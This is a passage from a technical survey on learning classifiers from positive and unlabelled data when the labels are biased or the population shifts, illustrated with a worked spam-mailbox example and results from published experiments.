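With this formula, an input is certain to be positive only if it always gets a label. The answer is still not unique if some inputs are known to be certainly positive but get labels only some of the time. Let k be the largest value of h, reached at those inputs. Then r = (h/k)^a and e = k^a·h^(1−a) fit for every a with 0 < a ≤ 1. With k = 0.8, an input with h = 0.2 has a posterior of 0.25 if a = 1, which is the SCAR answer, and about 0.71 if a = 1/4. Gerych and colleagues get a unique answer by also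 assuming that e is a constant multiple of r, which amounts to setting a = 1/2.

All these solutions rank inputs the same way, because r rises with h. Kato et al. (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, therefore aim for a score that ranks inputs correctly, and describe the classifier as only partially identified. Turning the score into decisions still requires a threshold.

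### When both classes change

Suppose the learner knows everything about last year's mail, including which emails were spam. This year's unlabelled mail is 50 per cent invoices, 20 per cent newsletters and 30 per cent personal mail, with no lottery offers, and half of it is spam. If both classes may have changed in any way, the spam could be all the invoices, or it could be everything else. Each email is spam in exactly one of these two cases, so a classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100 per cent, and at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. Last year's mail doesn't help the learner choose between the cases, because no assumption connects it to this year's.

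Hammoudeh and Lowd state that learning is impossible in this situation without more data or assumptions. Sakai and Shimizu, who analyse changes in one class at a time, do not prove an impossibility result.

Liu, Yeh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Positive and Unlabeled Data* that source positives and target unlabelled data do not determine the class prior or the two target class-conditional distributions. Their proof moves a fixed fraction of the hidden positives into the negative class, which lowers the prior and leaves u_T unchanged. Knowing the prior would not solve the problem, because the two mailboxes above have the same prior.

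To address this, Liu and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the density ratio between each target class and the labelled positives is linear in the features. Even then, the data determine the two classes only up to swapping their names, as in the mailbox example. They suggest deciding which class is positive with a further assumption, such as a positive-class prior below one half. The model also requires target positives to occur only where labelled positives can, so it does not cover spammers who switch to an entirely new kind of email.

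### Fixed negatives that nobody has observed

Assuming that the negatives stay the same does not help by itself. Suppose the learner has last year's labelled spam and this year's unlabelled mail, but not last year's unlabelled mail. Both of the worlds above are then compatible with fixed negatives, because legitimate mail may have consisted of newsletters and personal mail in both years, or entirely of bills in both years. Any classifier therefore still has an error of at least 50 per cent in at least one of these worlds.

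Last year's unlabelled mail shows that legitimate mail included some bills but did not consist entirely of them. Invoices made up 6 per cent of last year's mail. They would have made up 60 per cent if all legitimate mail had been bills, and there would have been none if no legitimate mail had been bills. A fair sample of legitimate mail from either year would also rule out both extremes.

Last year's labels must also be a fair sample of last year's spam. Otherwise the learner cannot tell unreported spam from legitimate mail in last year's pool, and again cannot separate e from r.

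### Labelled negatives are not enough either

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved limits for a learner that has labelled source examples of both classes and unlabelled target examples. The limits also apply to PU learning, because anyone with such data could discard the negative labels and use a PU method.

Ben-David and colleagues examined three common assumptions: that covariate shift holds, that the source and target inputs are similarly distributed as far as the chosen family of classifiers can distinguish them, and that a single classifier in the family has low error on both populations. Earlier work had shown that the last two are enough together. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If it does, then for any learner and any sample size, some labelling of the target gives the learner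 an error of at least 50 per cent with a probability of at least one half.

One construction places points at equal steps along a line. The source uses the odd-numbered points and the target the even-numbered ones. When the steps are small, every interval contains nearly the same share of source and target points, so the two input distributions count as similar. The original construction makes all the source points negative, but swapping the classes makes them all positive, as in PU learning. The target points may be all positive or all negative. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs in both populations, so no posterior changes. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so its target errors in the two cases add up to 100 per cent.

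Ben-David and colleagues point out that learning can fail even when the source and target populations overlap. The target points could make up a tiny share of the source. With unlimited data the learner would see their labels, so the posterior would be identifiable, but for any fixed sample size the share can be so small that the learner will probably never see one. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the domain grows, even under much stronger assumptions.

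Importance weighting, the basis of Sakai and Shimizu's method, gives source examples more weight where inputs are more common in the target than in the source. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same source data and the same target inputs. In the first, the target labels agree with the source labels at the same inputs, and weighting brings the error close to zero, while unweighted training has an error close to 100 per cent. In the second, the target labels are reversed, so weighting has an error close to 100 per cent and unweighted training has an error close to zero. Because the training data are the same in both tasks, a learner cannot tell from them which method to use.

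### What the remedies rule out

Each method in the following sections removes a premise of one of these arguments, either with an assumption or with extra data.

| Premise | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Some positives never get a label | A minimum chance of a label for every group of positives (Mansouri and Ben-David) |
| The chance of a label varies freely among positives | A constant chance (Elkan and Noto), or one proportional to the posterior, with some inputs certainly positive (Gerych and colleagues) |
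| The same input can belong to either class | Classes that do not overlap (Gerych and colleagues) |
| Both classes change without restriction | The same posterior at each input (Sakai and Shimizu), fixed negatives (Hammoudeh and Lowd), or log-linear density ratios (Liu and colleagues) |
| Nothing reveals the fixed negatives | Source unlabelled data and the source class prior (Hammoudeh and Lowd) |
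| The only target data are one unlabelled sample | A few labelled target positives (*Importance-Weighted Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation*), or a second unlabelled sample with a different share of positives (Kumagai and colleagues) |

An assumption can produce a unique answer and still be wrong. If we assumed covariate shift, we would conclude that this year's invoices and personal mail are as harmless as last year's, and that 18 per cent of newsletters are spam. The filter would then flag nothing, and its error would be 50 per cent because half of this year's mail is spam. These posteriors imply a spam share of only 3.6 per cent, which would reveal the mistake only to someone who knew the true share.

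An algorithm can return an estimate even when its identifying assumption fails. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) observes that some methods leave this assumption out of the algorithm and use it only afterwards, to guarantee that the estimate is well defined.

### Are these worlds contrived?

Interleaved points on a line may never arise in practice, and real problems may be easier. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. If every odd-numbered point is positive, most people would guess that the even-numbered points are too, and they would usually be right.

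Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. They instead average a learner's error over a distribution of possible worlds. The learner knows this distribution, so the best learner predicts whichever label is more probable given the data.

In the four-cell example, suppose that, before seeing any data, the learner gives a 90 per cent chance to the world where cells 1 and 2 are positive, and 10 per cent to the world where cells 1 and 3 are. It should label cells 1 and 2 positive. It then has a 90 per cent chance of making no errors and a 10 per cent chance of misclassifying half the inputs, for an average error of 5 per cent. The data are equally likely in both worlds, so they don't change these odds. The low average error therefore depends entirely on the learner's prior belief,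 and the classifier will be wrong if that belief is wrong. Dong and colleagues also prove that the uncertainty about target labels that remains after seeing the data puts a lower limit on any learner's average error.

These arguments do not imply that learning will fail in a typical application, so the objection is correct on that point. They do show that success depends on more than the data, and calling a world contrived is a judgement about which worlds are likely. Ben-David and colleagues want that judgement stated as assumptions that an expert in the field can assess. For example, an epidemiologist may well know whether uninsured patients are ill less often or only diagnosed less often, even though the records cannot show which.

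Some of the situations in which a classifier fails are quite ordinary. Liu and colleagues cite research on prostate cancer in which 20 to 40 per cent of the supposedly healthy control group had undetected cancer, and they think these patients probably had milder or less typical symptoms than the diagnosed ones. Spammers actively look for cases where a filter fails.

The choice of assumption can also matter a great deal in experiments. Gerych and colleagues tested one method that assumes the classes do not overlap and another that assumes the chance of a label is proportional to the posterior. On Adult, a set of census records, they made the classes overlap and labelled positives in proportion to the posterior. The no-overlap method had an error of 75 per cent and the proportional method 25 per cent. On bank records with little overlap and arbitrary labelling, the errors were 6 and 22 per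 cent respectively.

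## Recovery when the labels are a biased selection of the target positives

Labelled positives can be a biased sample even when they come from the target population, because some positives are more likely to be labelled than others. The bias can be removed completely if every positive has some chance of being labelled and the propensity score e(x) is known. Otherwise, recovery requires an assumption or extra data, and the choice determines whether it yields the posterior, a decision threshold, or only a ranking.

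### Counting one label as several positives

A fraction e(x) of the positives with features x get labels. Dividing by c, the average of e(x) over all positives, makes the shares add up to one, which gives the formula for labelled positives introduced earlier:

p_S(x) = e(x)·p_T(x)/c.

Multiplying p_S(x) by c/e(x) recovers p_T(x), but only where e(x) is above zero.

Suppose 1,000 of this year's emails consist of 450 fake invoices, 50 real bills, 50 spam newsletters, 150 legitimate newsletters and 300 personal emails. If users report 60 per cent of the fake invoices but only 10 per cent of the spam newsletters, they report 270 invoices and 5 newsletters, so c is 275/500, or 0.55. Newsletters are 10 per cent of the spam but only 1.8 per cent of the reports.

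A learner that treated the reports as a representative sample, and was given the total of 500 spam emails, would multiply both counts by 500/275 and estimate 491 fake invoices and 9 spam newsletters. It would still correctly flag only invoices, but it would estimate its error at 1.8 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, correct the counts with the propensity score. A labelled example with propensity e represents itself and 1/e − 1 unlabelled positives. The learner has counted those unlabelled positives as negatives, so it must subtract them from the negative count. Each labelled example therefore counts as 1/e positives and 1 − 1/e negatives, which is a negative number whenever e is below 1. Each unlabelled example counts as one negative.

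| Kind of email | Reported | e | Positives counted | Unreported | Correction to negatives | Negatives counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 270 | 0.6 | 450 | 230 | −180 | 50 |
| Newsletters | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 195 | −45 | 150 |
| Personal mail | 0 | – | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The counts of spam and legitimate mail are now exactly right, and the learner did not need to know the class prior.

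The same weights work for any loss. Write ℓ⁺ for the loss on an example if it is positive and ℓ⁻ for the loss if it is negative. A labelled example contributes ℓ⁺/e + (1 − 1/e)·ℓ⁻ to the estimated risk, and an unlabelled one contributes ℓ⁻. A positive gets a label with probability e, so on average it contributes

e·[ℓ⁺/e + (1 − 1/e)·ℓ⁻] + (1 − e)·ℓ⁻ = ℓ⁺,

which is what it would contribute if the learner knew its class. A negative never gets a label and always contributes ℓ⁻. The estimate is therefore unbiased. As *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) stresses, the learner needs e only for the labelled examples.

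Bekker and colleagues show why training fails when the classifier's own predictions are used to estimate the missing labels and the expected loss is minimised under those estimates. If a classifier gives every example probability 1 of being positive, every unlabelled example is also estimated to be positive, so the expected loss is zero whatever the data.

### Positives that rarely get a label

The weighted estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. A positive that has probability e of being labelled counts as 1/e if it is labelled and as 0 if not, so its weight has mean 1 and variance (1 − e)/e. This variance is about 0.1 at e = 0.9, 9 at e = 0.1 and 99 at e = 0.01.

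In the mailbox, the estimated number of fake invoices has a standard deviation of about 17 around its true value of 450. For spam newsletters, the standard deviation is about 21 around a true value of only 50. If users reported 1 per cent of the spam newsletters, there would be no reports of them 61 per cent of the time, and the estimate would be zero. One report would give an estimate of 100 spam newsletters, and three would give an estimate of 300, although there are only 200 newsletters in total.

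Bekker and colleagues give a bound on the distance between the estimated and true risk that depends on the number of examples and the largest loss, but not on e. The bound fails when e is small. For example, if there are 100 positives, each labelled with probability e = 0.01, and a classifier misses all of them, the true error is 1 and the estimate equals the number of labels. In 63 per cent of draws that number is not 1, so the estimate is off by at least 1. Under the bound, the estimate should be within 0.14 of the true error in 95 per cent of draws.

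A wrong value of e causes a bias that more data does not remove. If the learner uses ê in place of e, each positive counts on average as e/ê positives. Suppose users report 10 per cent of spam newsletters, but ê is 4 per cent. The learner then counts 125 of the 200 newsletters as spam, flags them all, and doubles its error from 10 to 20 per cent. If ê is 25 per cent, it counts 20 as spam and its decisions stay correct. Underestimates are generally more dangerous, because the weight 1/ê grows without limit as ê approaches zero. Errors in ê for negatives do no harm, since negatives never get labels.

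### Labelling that depends on a few known features

Usually e(x) is unknown, and the data determine only the probability of a label, h(x) = e(x)·r(x), where r is the posterior. One way to separate e from r is to assume that e depends only on certain known features. Bekker and Davis argue that this is often realistic, because the labellers may not have had the other features or been able to interpret them.

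Within a group of examples that agree on these features, e is constant, so the labelled positives are an unbiased sample of that group's positives. If each group contains some inputs that are certainly positive, the learner can estimate e as the fraction of those inputs that are labelled. Dividing h by e then gives the full posterior. In Bekker and Davis's example of a classifier for commercial web pages, any page with a "buy" button is commercial, whatever tags the labeller saw when choosing pages.

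This resolves the earlier example in which 10 per cent of insured patients and 5 per cent of uninsured patients had a diagnosis. Suppose a certain test result always means illness, and doctors have diagnosed half of the insured patients who had this result but only a quarter of the uninsured ones. Then e is 0.5 for insured patients and 0.25 for uninsured ones, so 20 per cent of each group is ill.

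The answer is wrong if the test result fails to guarantee illness in even one group. If only half of the uninsured patients with this result were ill, doctors would have diagnosed 12.5 per cent of them. The learner would then estimate e as 0.125 and the share of uninsured patients who are ill as 40 per cent, twice the true figure. The method also fails if doctors took account of a feature, such as age, that is not on the learner's list.

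Fitting a separate model to each group wastes data, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features. Bekker and Davis instead fit one classifier and one propensity model to all the data, using expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting models to the guesses. An unlabelled example has probability

r(1 − e)/(1 − e·r)

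of being positive. For an unreported invoice in the mailbox this is 0.9 × 0.4/0.46, or about 0.78, which matches the 180 fake invoices among the 230 unreported ones. The procedure computes this probability for every unlabelled example, uses the results as weights to refit both models, and repeats.

Bekker and Davis multiply the estimated propensities of unlabelled examples by 0.9 in each round to steer away from the trivial solution, in which the propensity e is 1 everywhere. If the classes overlap, Bekker and colleagues advise retraining the classifier with the weighted risk, using the resulting propensities.

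Bekker and Davis tested the method on twelve tasks of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, where the presence of three known words determined a post's chance of being labelled. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are positive with the share of positives that get flagged. Their method scored 0.64 to 0.80, close to the 0.63 to 0.82 they obtained with the true propensities. Assuming fair labels gave 0.56 to 0.66, and training separate models for each group gave 0.36 to 0.43. They gave the method the correct three words, so the experiment does not show how it performs when the list is wrong.

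### Likelier positives getting more labels

Another approach needs no list of features and assumes, as Kato et al. do, that inputs more likely to be positive are also more likely to be labelled. Under this assumption, an ordinary classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples gives the best ranking, but not the posterior or the threshold.

The assumption fails when the most typical positives are the hardest to notice. Suppose 90 per cent of invoices and 25 per cent of newsletters are spam. Users report only 20 per cent of the fake invoices, because they look real, and 90 per cent of the spam newsletters, because they are annoying. Users then report 18 per cent of all invoices (0.9 × 0.2) and 22.5 per cent of all newsletters (0.25 × 0.9), so the ranking puts newsletters first. Flagging the top half of the mail would catch all the newsletters and three-fifths of the invoices,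 and would misclassify 36 per cent of the mail.

A single threshold on h gives the best decisions as long as every input that is more likely positive than negative is labelled more often than every input that is more likely negative. h doesn't have to rank the inputs correctly within each of these two groups. In the mailbox with few reported invoices, this condition fails, and no threshold on h gives the best decisions.

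In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) also try to find a threshold. They combine results from robust statistics with a new assumption about labelling, which they show is more general than several common ones, and report better predictions and shorter run times than existing methods. The new assumption still restricts how labels arise. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* lists their method among those that restrict the form of the propensity score, and warns that such methods do much worse when their assumptions fail.

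To recover the posterior, one has to assume more. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, linked the chance of a label to the "probabilistic gap", the difference between an input's probabilities of being positive and negative. Gerych and colleagues use a stricter version, in which e is proportional to the posterior: e = k·r for some constant k. It follows that

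h = e·r = k·r².

If some inputs are certain to be positive, then r = 1 at those inputs and h reaches its maximum, k. The learner can therefore set k to the largest labelling rate and calculate r = √(h/k) and e = √(k·h).

This version suits a person who labels objects in photographs and tends to skip the blurred ones. If every positive is in fact equally likely to be labelled, then h = c·r, the largest labelling rate is c, and the formula gives √r instead of r. A kind of email that is 30 per cent spam gets an estimated posterior of 55 per cent, and the classifier flags everything with a true posterior above 25 per cent instead of 50. The ranking is still correct, because √r rises with r.

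The method also needs an accurate estimate of h, because one overestimate at the top of its range changes k and therefore every posterior. Gerych and colleagues found that a poor model of h made their results worse, but that the method still did well when e rose with the posterior without being exactly proportional to it.

### Classes that do not overlap

If every input is either certainly positive or certainly negative, the classifier can be recovered whatever form e takes, as long as e is above zero for all positives. The posterior is 1 at every positive input, so h equals e there, and h is zero at every negative input. An input is therefore positive exactly when h is above zero, meaning that examples like it sometimes get labels. Gerych and colleagues call the assumption that every input is certain "local certainty", but Bekker and Davis use the term for a single region of certain positives.

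When the labelled positives are an unbiased sample of the target positives, PU learning usually needs weaker conditions, such as irreducibility, which requires that the negative distribution not be a mixture containing the positive distribution. Gerych and colleagues prove that irreducibility is not enough to identify an unrestricted propensity score.

The no-overlap method was tested on 20 groups of positives given random propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, its propensity estimates were off by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.20 for Bekker and colleagues' procedure and 0.30 for assuming a constant propensity. On Yelp reviews, the corresponding errors were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.25. When the propensities were instead proportional to the posterior, the method that assumes this did slightly better than the no-overlap method, with errors of 0.09 versus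 0.10 on the photographs and 0.04 versus 0.08 on the reviews.

The classes in the mailbox do overlap. Invoices get reported 54 per cent of the time and newsletters 2.5 per cent. If the learner uses these rates as propensities, it counts 270/0.54 = 500 spam invoices and 5/0.025 = 200 spam newsletters, which is every invoice and every newsletter in the mailbox. Weighting labelled examples by 1/h always makes them represent the whole population, including the negatives, wherever labels occur.

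#### Normalised weights

*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies propensity weights to deep networks. It divides each weight 1/ê by the sum of all the weights and takes the total share of positives from a known class prior, so an error that multiplies every ê by the same factor cancels. If every estimate is half the true propensity, for instance, ordinary weighting counts 1,000 spam emails in the mailbox instead of 500, while normalised weighting still counts 500. PUe therefore needs only the relative sizes of the propensities, but it does not correct errors that differ between kinds of positive.

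PUe obtains ê by training a network to separate labelled from unlabelled examples. This estimates h up to a constant, rather than e, so the relative weights are right only if all positives have about the same posterior, as they do when the classes do not overlap. In the mailbox, normalising the counts of 500 and 200 to a total of 500 gives 357 spam invoices and 143 spam newsletters. The filter would flag both kinds, for an error of 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the bias were ignored.

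The classes in PUe's experiments were mostly easy to tell apart. On MNIST, the positives were even digits, with 65 per cent of the labels on one digit and 3 per cent on the least-labelled digit. On CIFAR-10, the positives were vehicles, and the labels were similarly imbalanced. The third dataset contained images for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and its propensities were unknown. Wang and colleagues added the weights to several methods, including nnPU and Dist-PU, a newer method that uses the class prior to correct a tendency to predict negatives. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

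| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnPU | 87.8 | 82.5 | 69.2 |
| nnPU, estimated propensities | 92.5 | 83.3 | 69.4 |
| nnPU, true propensities | 92.9 | 84.2 | unknown |
| Dist-PU | 89.8 | 84.5 | 69.7 |
| Dist-PU, estimated propensities | 92.6 | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Dist-PU, true propensities | 91.7 | 86.2 | unknown |

Normalising accounts for part of the gain. Without it, weighted nnPU reached 91.0 per cent on MNIST. On the Alzheimer's data, the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues labelled the four kinds of vehicle equally often, the weights were unnecessary and made almost no difference (91.8 per cent with them, 91.9 without).

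They also penalise the network if its propensities do not add up to the number of labelled examples. The penalty is meant to stop the network from memorising the labels, which would give labelled examples a propensity near 1 and all others a propensity near 0. But these memorised propensities also add up to the number of labelled examples, so the penalty alone does not rule them out. On CIFAR-10, the penalty slightly raised the accuracy of Dist-PU with weights, from 86.4 to 87.0 per cent.

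### Confidence scores on the labelled positives

Extra information can replace assumptions about labelling. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* assumes that each labelled positive has a confidence score equal to the posterior r(x) at its features. A reported newsletter is certainly spam, but its score is 0.25 because only a quarter of emails with the same features are spam. Such scores may already exist, for example as the fraction of annotators who labelled an item positive, a radiologist's rating of how likely a scan is to show cancer, or a bank's fraud score.

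The learner estimates h by separating labelled from unlabelled examples, then computes e = h/r. This gives 0.54/0.9 = 0.6 for reported invoices and 0.025/0.25 = 0.1 for reported newsletters, which are the true propensities. If the scores are exact, the learner can recover the weighted counts and the posterior even when the classes overlap, as long as essentially every positive has some chance of being labelled.

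The paper itself aims at a ranking and measures it by the AUC, the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The learner has no negatives, but it can compare positives with examples from the whole population. A fraction 1 − π of those are negatives. The rest are positives, and two random positives are equally likely to come in either order. With a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid, these comparisons contribute exactly one half on average, whatever the classifier does. The loss against the whole population is therefore

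(1 − π)·(loss against negatives) + π/2,

and minimising it also minimises the loss against negatives. The learner does not need to know π or c, because they only rescale the loss or add a constant.

#### Distorted scores

People and classifiers are often overconfident or underconfident, so suppose the available score is g(r) instead of r, where g is any strictly increasing function. The labelled examples have density proportional to h(x)·u(x), where u is the distribution of all inputs. Weighting them by g(r(x))/h(x) cancels h and leaves a density proportional to g(r(x))·u(x). The goal of training is then to find the ranking that best separates this weighted distribution from u, which is the one that orders inputs by the ratio of the two densities. That ratio is proportional to g(r(x)), and since g is strictly increasing, it gives the same order as r(x).

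Squaring the scores in the mailbox gives 0.81 for invoices and 0.0625 for newsletters. The weighted count of spam is then 405 of the 500 invoices and 12.5 of the 200 newsletters, which is wrong, but invoices still rank first. Taking cube roots instead raises the newsletters' score to 0.63, which is still below the invoices' score, but a filter that flags everything above one half would now flag newsletters. Distortions like these preserve the ranking but not the posterior or the threshold. A distortion that scored newsletters above invoices would change the ranking too.

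The argument fails if every score is set to 1, because a constant function is not strictly increasing. The weights then become 1/h, and all inputs that can be labelled tie for the highest rank, which is harmless only if the classes do not overlap.

#### Results

The main experiments used 5,000 training examples, of which 5 to 20 per cent were positive. One in ten positives was labelled, which gave 25 to 100 labelled positives. On the image datasets, 90 per cent of the labels went to some of the positive classes and 10 per cent to the others. On the two medical survey datasets, positives close to the average positive got 90 per cent of the labels. The table gives AUCs averaged over the four proportions of positives.

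| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Diabetes | Blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.898 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.864 | 0.734 | 0.551 |
| Same method, all scores set to 1 | 0.877 | 0.937 | 0.667 | 0.837 | 0.693 | 0.529 |
| AUC method that assumes fair labels | 0.883 | 0.941 | 0.670 | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.540 |
| Kato et al. | 0.884 | 0.947 | 0.597 | 0.844 | 0.723 | 0.545 |
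| Labelled versus unlabelled | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.533 | 0.801 | 0.736 | 0.541 |
| nnPU | 0.820 | 0.930 | 0.489 | 0.482 | 0.523 | 0.485 |

Confidence scores gave the best result, or one statistically tied with it, on every dataset. But they beat the AUC method that ignores the bias by only a small margin, at most 1.7 points, and did marginally worse than it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Much of their advantage over nnPU probably comes from training for the AUC with very few positives rather than from correcting the bias.

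A method designed for biased labels does not always beat one that ignores the bias. In the rerun, Kato et al.'s method beat the AUC method that assumes fair labels by less than one point on four datasets, but lost to it by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on SVHN. The paper attributes this to the experiment, which violated the method's assumption that likelier positives are labelled more often. But the violation cannot be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment likelier positives were labelled more often, and on SVHN Kato et al.'s method still reached only 0.583, compared with 0.665 for the method that assumes fair labels. Another reason may be that Kato et al. did not design their method to maximise the AUC.

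The experiments also included Gerych and colleagues' proportional method. Its AUCs were identical to those of the plain classifier that separates labelled from unlabelled examples, because the square root in the formula r = √(h/k) does not change the order of the examples. The proportionality assumption can therefore improve the threshold and the posterior, but not the ranking.

The confidence scores in the main experiments came from a classifier trained on 10,000 examples with labels of both classes. Anyone with that many labels could train on them directly, so these results show how much good scores help, but not how easy they are to get. Scores from human annotators helped less. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 annotators per image, the AUC was 0.599 with the scores and 0.600 with every score set to 1, because the annotators agreed on most images and the average score was close to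 1. On a similar version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the scores raised the AUC from 0.819 to 0.829, but the method that assumes fair labels reached 0.832.

Random errors do more harm than systematic ones because they can change the order of the scores. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the scores lowered the AUC from 0.898 to 0.888 on MNIST and from 0.667 to 0.616 on SVHN. On SVHN, setting every score to 1 would have worked better than using the noisy scores.

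Rare labels also remain a problem, because the paper's error bound grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the smallest estimated chance of a label. To limit this, the method raises any estimate of h below 0.01 to 0.01, so that no weight exceeds 100. On MNIST most weights were below 10, but the largest was about 84. Capping the weights reduces noise but adds some bias, because the positives least likely to be labelled then count for less than they should. In the experiments, moving the cut-off for h anywhere between 0.001 and 0.1 changed the AUC by less than two points on every dataset.

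## Recovery when only the mix of inputs changes

Propensity weights let a few labelled positives stand in for unlabelled ones from the same population. When the labels come from a different population, similar weights can let source data stand in for target data, as long as each input means the same in both. This is the covariate shift assumption: u_S and u_T may differ, but the posterior at each input stays the same,

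π_S·p_S(x)/u_S(x) = π_T·p_T(x)/u_T(x).

When only the mix of inputs changes, newsletters may become more or less common, but if 18 per cent of them were spam last year, 18 per cent must be spam this year. The class prior and the distribution of inputs within each class may change as a result.

### Weighting the source data

The importance weight w(x) = u_T(x)/u_S(x) is 2 for an input that is twice as common in the target as in the source. Multiplying both sides of the equation by u_T(x) gives

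w(x)·π_S·p_S(x) = π_T·p_T(x).

So source positives weighted by w are distributed like target positives, and source unlabelled data weighted by w are distributed like target inputs. Sakai and Shimizu make both substitutions in the three-term PU risk. With ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ again for the loss on an example as a positive and as a negative, the result, which they call the PUc risk, is

R = π_S·(average of w·(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) over source positives) + (average of w·ℓ⁻ over source unlabelled data).

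Besides the labelled and unlabelled data, the learner needs π_S but not π_T, which equals π_S times the average weight of the source positives.

Suppose the mailbox had changed in a way that satisfies the assumption, with the same posteriors as last year but a different mix of mail:

| Kind of email | Source mail u_S | Target mail u_T | Weight w | Posterior, both years | Source negatives n_S | Target negatives n_T |
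|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery offers | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Invoices | 0.06 | 0.2 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Newsletters | 0.22 | 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Personal mail | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The PUc risk of the filter that flags only lottery offers is 9.1 per cent. This is correct, because the filter misses the spam newsletters, which make up 18 per cent of half the mail. The same filter had an error of 4 per cent last year.

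That filter was the best last year and still is, because the best decision at each input depends only on the posterior. Sakai and Shimizu point out that weights are unnecessary if the model is flexible enough to fit the true relation between inputs and classes. They matter when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, because they affect where its errors fall.

For example, suppose a filter can only distinguish bulk mail (lottery offers and newsletters) from everything else. Last year, 58 of every 100 emails were bulk mail, and 40 of those 58 were spam. The best rule was to flag all bulk mail, which misclassified 18 per cent of emails. This year, 60 of every 100 emails are bulk mail, but only 19 of those 60 are spam. Flagging bulk mail would now misclassify 41 per cent of emails, compared with 19 per cent for flagging nothing. A learner trained on last year's emails without weights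 would still flag bulk mail, whereas weighting those emails to match this year's mix would lead it to flag nothing.

Sakai and Shimizu show the same effect on artificial data where the true boundary between the classes is bent. One straight line fits the boundary well where most source points lie, and a steeper line fits it where most target points lie. Weighting moves the learned line towards the steeper one.

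### Estimating the weights

In practice w is unknown, and the learner has to estimate it from the two unlabelled sets. Estimating both densities and dividing one by the other works poorly, because density estimation is itself a hard problem, so most methods fit the ratio directly. The average squared difference between a candidate function v and the true w, taken over the source, is

(average of v² over the source) − 2·(average of v over the target) + a constant.

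The learner can compute both averages from unlabelled data and choose the v that makes the total smallest.

Large weights cause trouble. In the example, newsletters are 10 per cent of last year's labelled spam but carry 48 per cent of its total weight, so a few labels have a large effect on the result. Where the source is very thin, the ratio may have no upper limit, even for two ordinary bell curves with different means. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, therefore estimate the relative ratio

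w_α(x) = u_T(x) / (α·u_T(x) + (1 − α)·u_S(x)),

which never exceeds 1/α. Sakai and Shimizu use this method in training. With α = 0.5, the weights in the example are 0.43, 1.54, 1.39 and 0.71. They correct for only part of the shift. The weighted bulk mail is now 46 per cent spam, compared with 69 per cent in the source and 32 per cent in the target. The simple filter still makes the right choice, but only narrowly.

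*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a similar compromise, which is to raise every weight to a power. A smaller power moves the weights closer to 1, which reduces their variance but corrects less of the shift. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, try to keep the full correction. They estimate the relative ratio, cap it just below 1/α, and convert it back to an ordinary ratio. They prove the estimates converge even if the true ratio is unbounded, provided very large weights are rare enough. Their analysis covers regression with ordinary labelled data, not PU learning.

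The last term of the PUc risk could also use target unlabelled data, which need no weights. Sakai and Shimizu found in preliminary experiments that weighted source data worked better, although one would expect target data to be more stable. They suggest that when both terms use weighted source data, errors in the estimated weights bias them in the same direction. The relative weights above show how a mismatch could arise with target data. They make lottery spam 15.7 per cent of the mail, but only 10 per cent of target mail is lottery offers, so subtracting the first from the second leaves a negative amount of legitimate mail.

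### Inputs the source never produced

Weighting also works only if the source covers every input that can occur in the target. Where u_S(x) is zero and u_T(x) is not, no finite weight can make the source match the target.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also point out that the posterior is arbitrary wherever a population has no examples, so the assumption that it stays the same has no meaning there. They propose matching each target input with nearby source inputs and comparing the label distributions in each pair. This comparison is meaningful, but it requires labelled data from both populations, and a PU learner has no target labels.

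If the last term uses target unlabelled data, the source needs to cover only the target positives, which is the condition Hammoudeh and Lowd state. The formula then counts every input that is new in the target as negative. This is harmless for a new kind of legitimate mail, but the filter would let a completely new kind of spam through.

### The 2019 experiments

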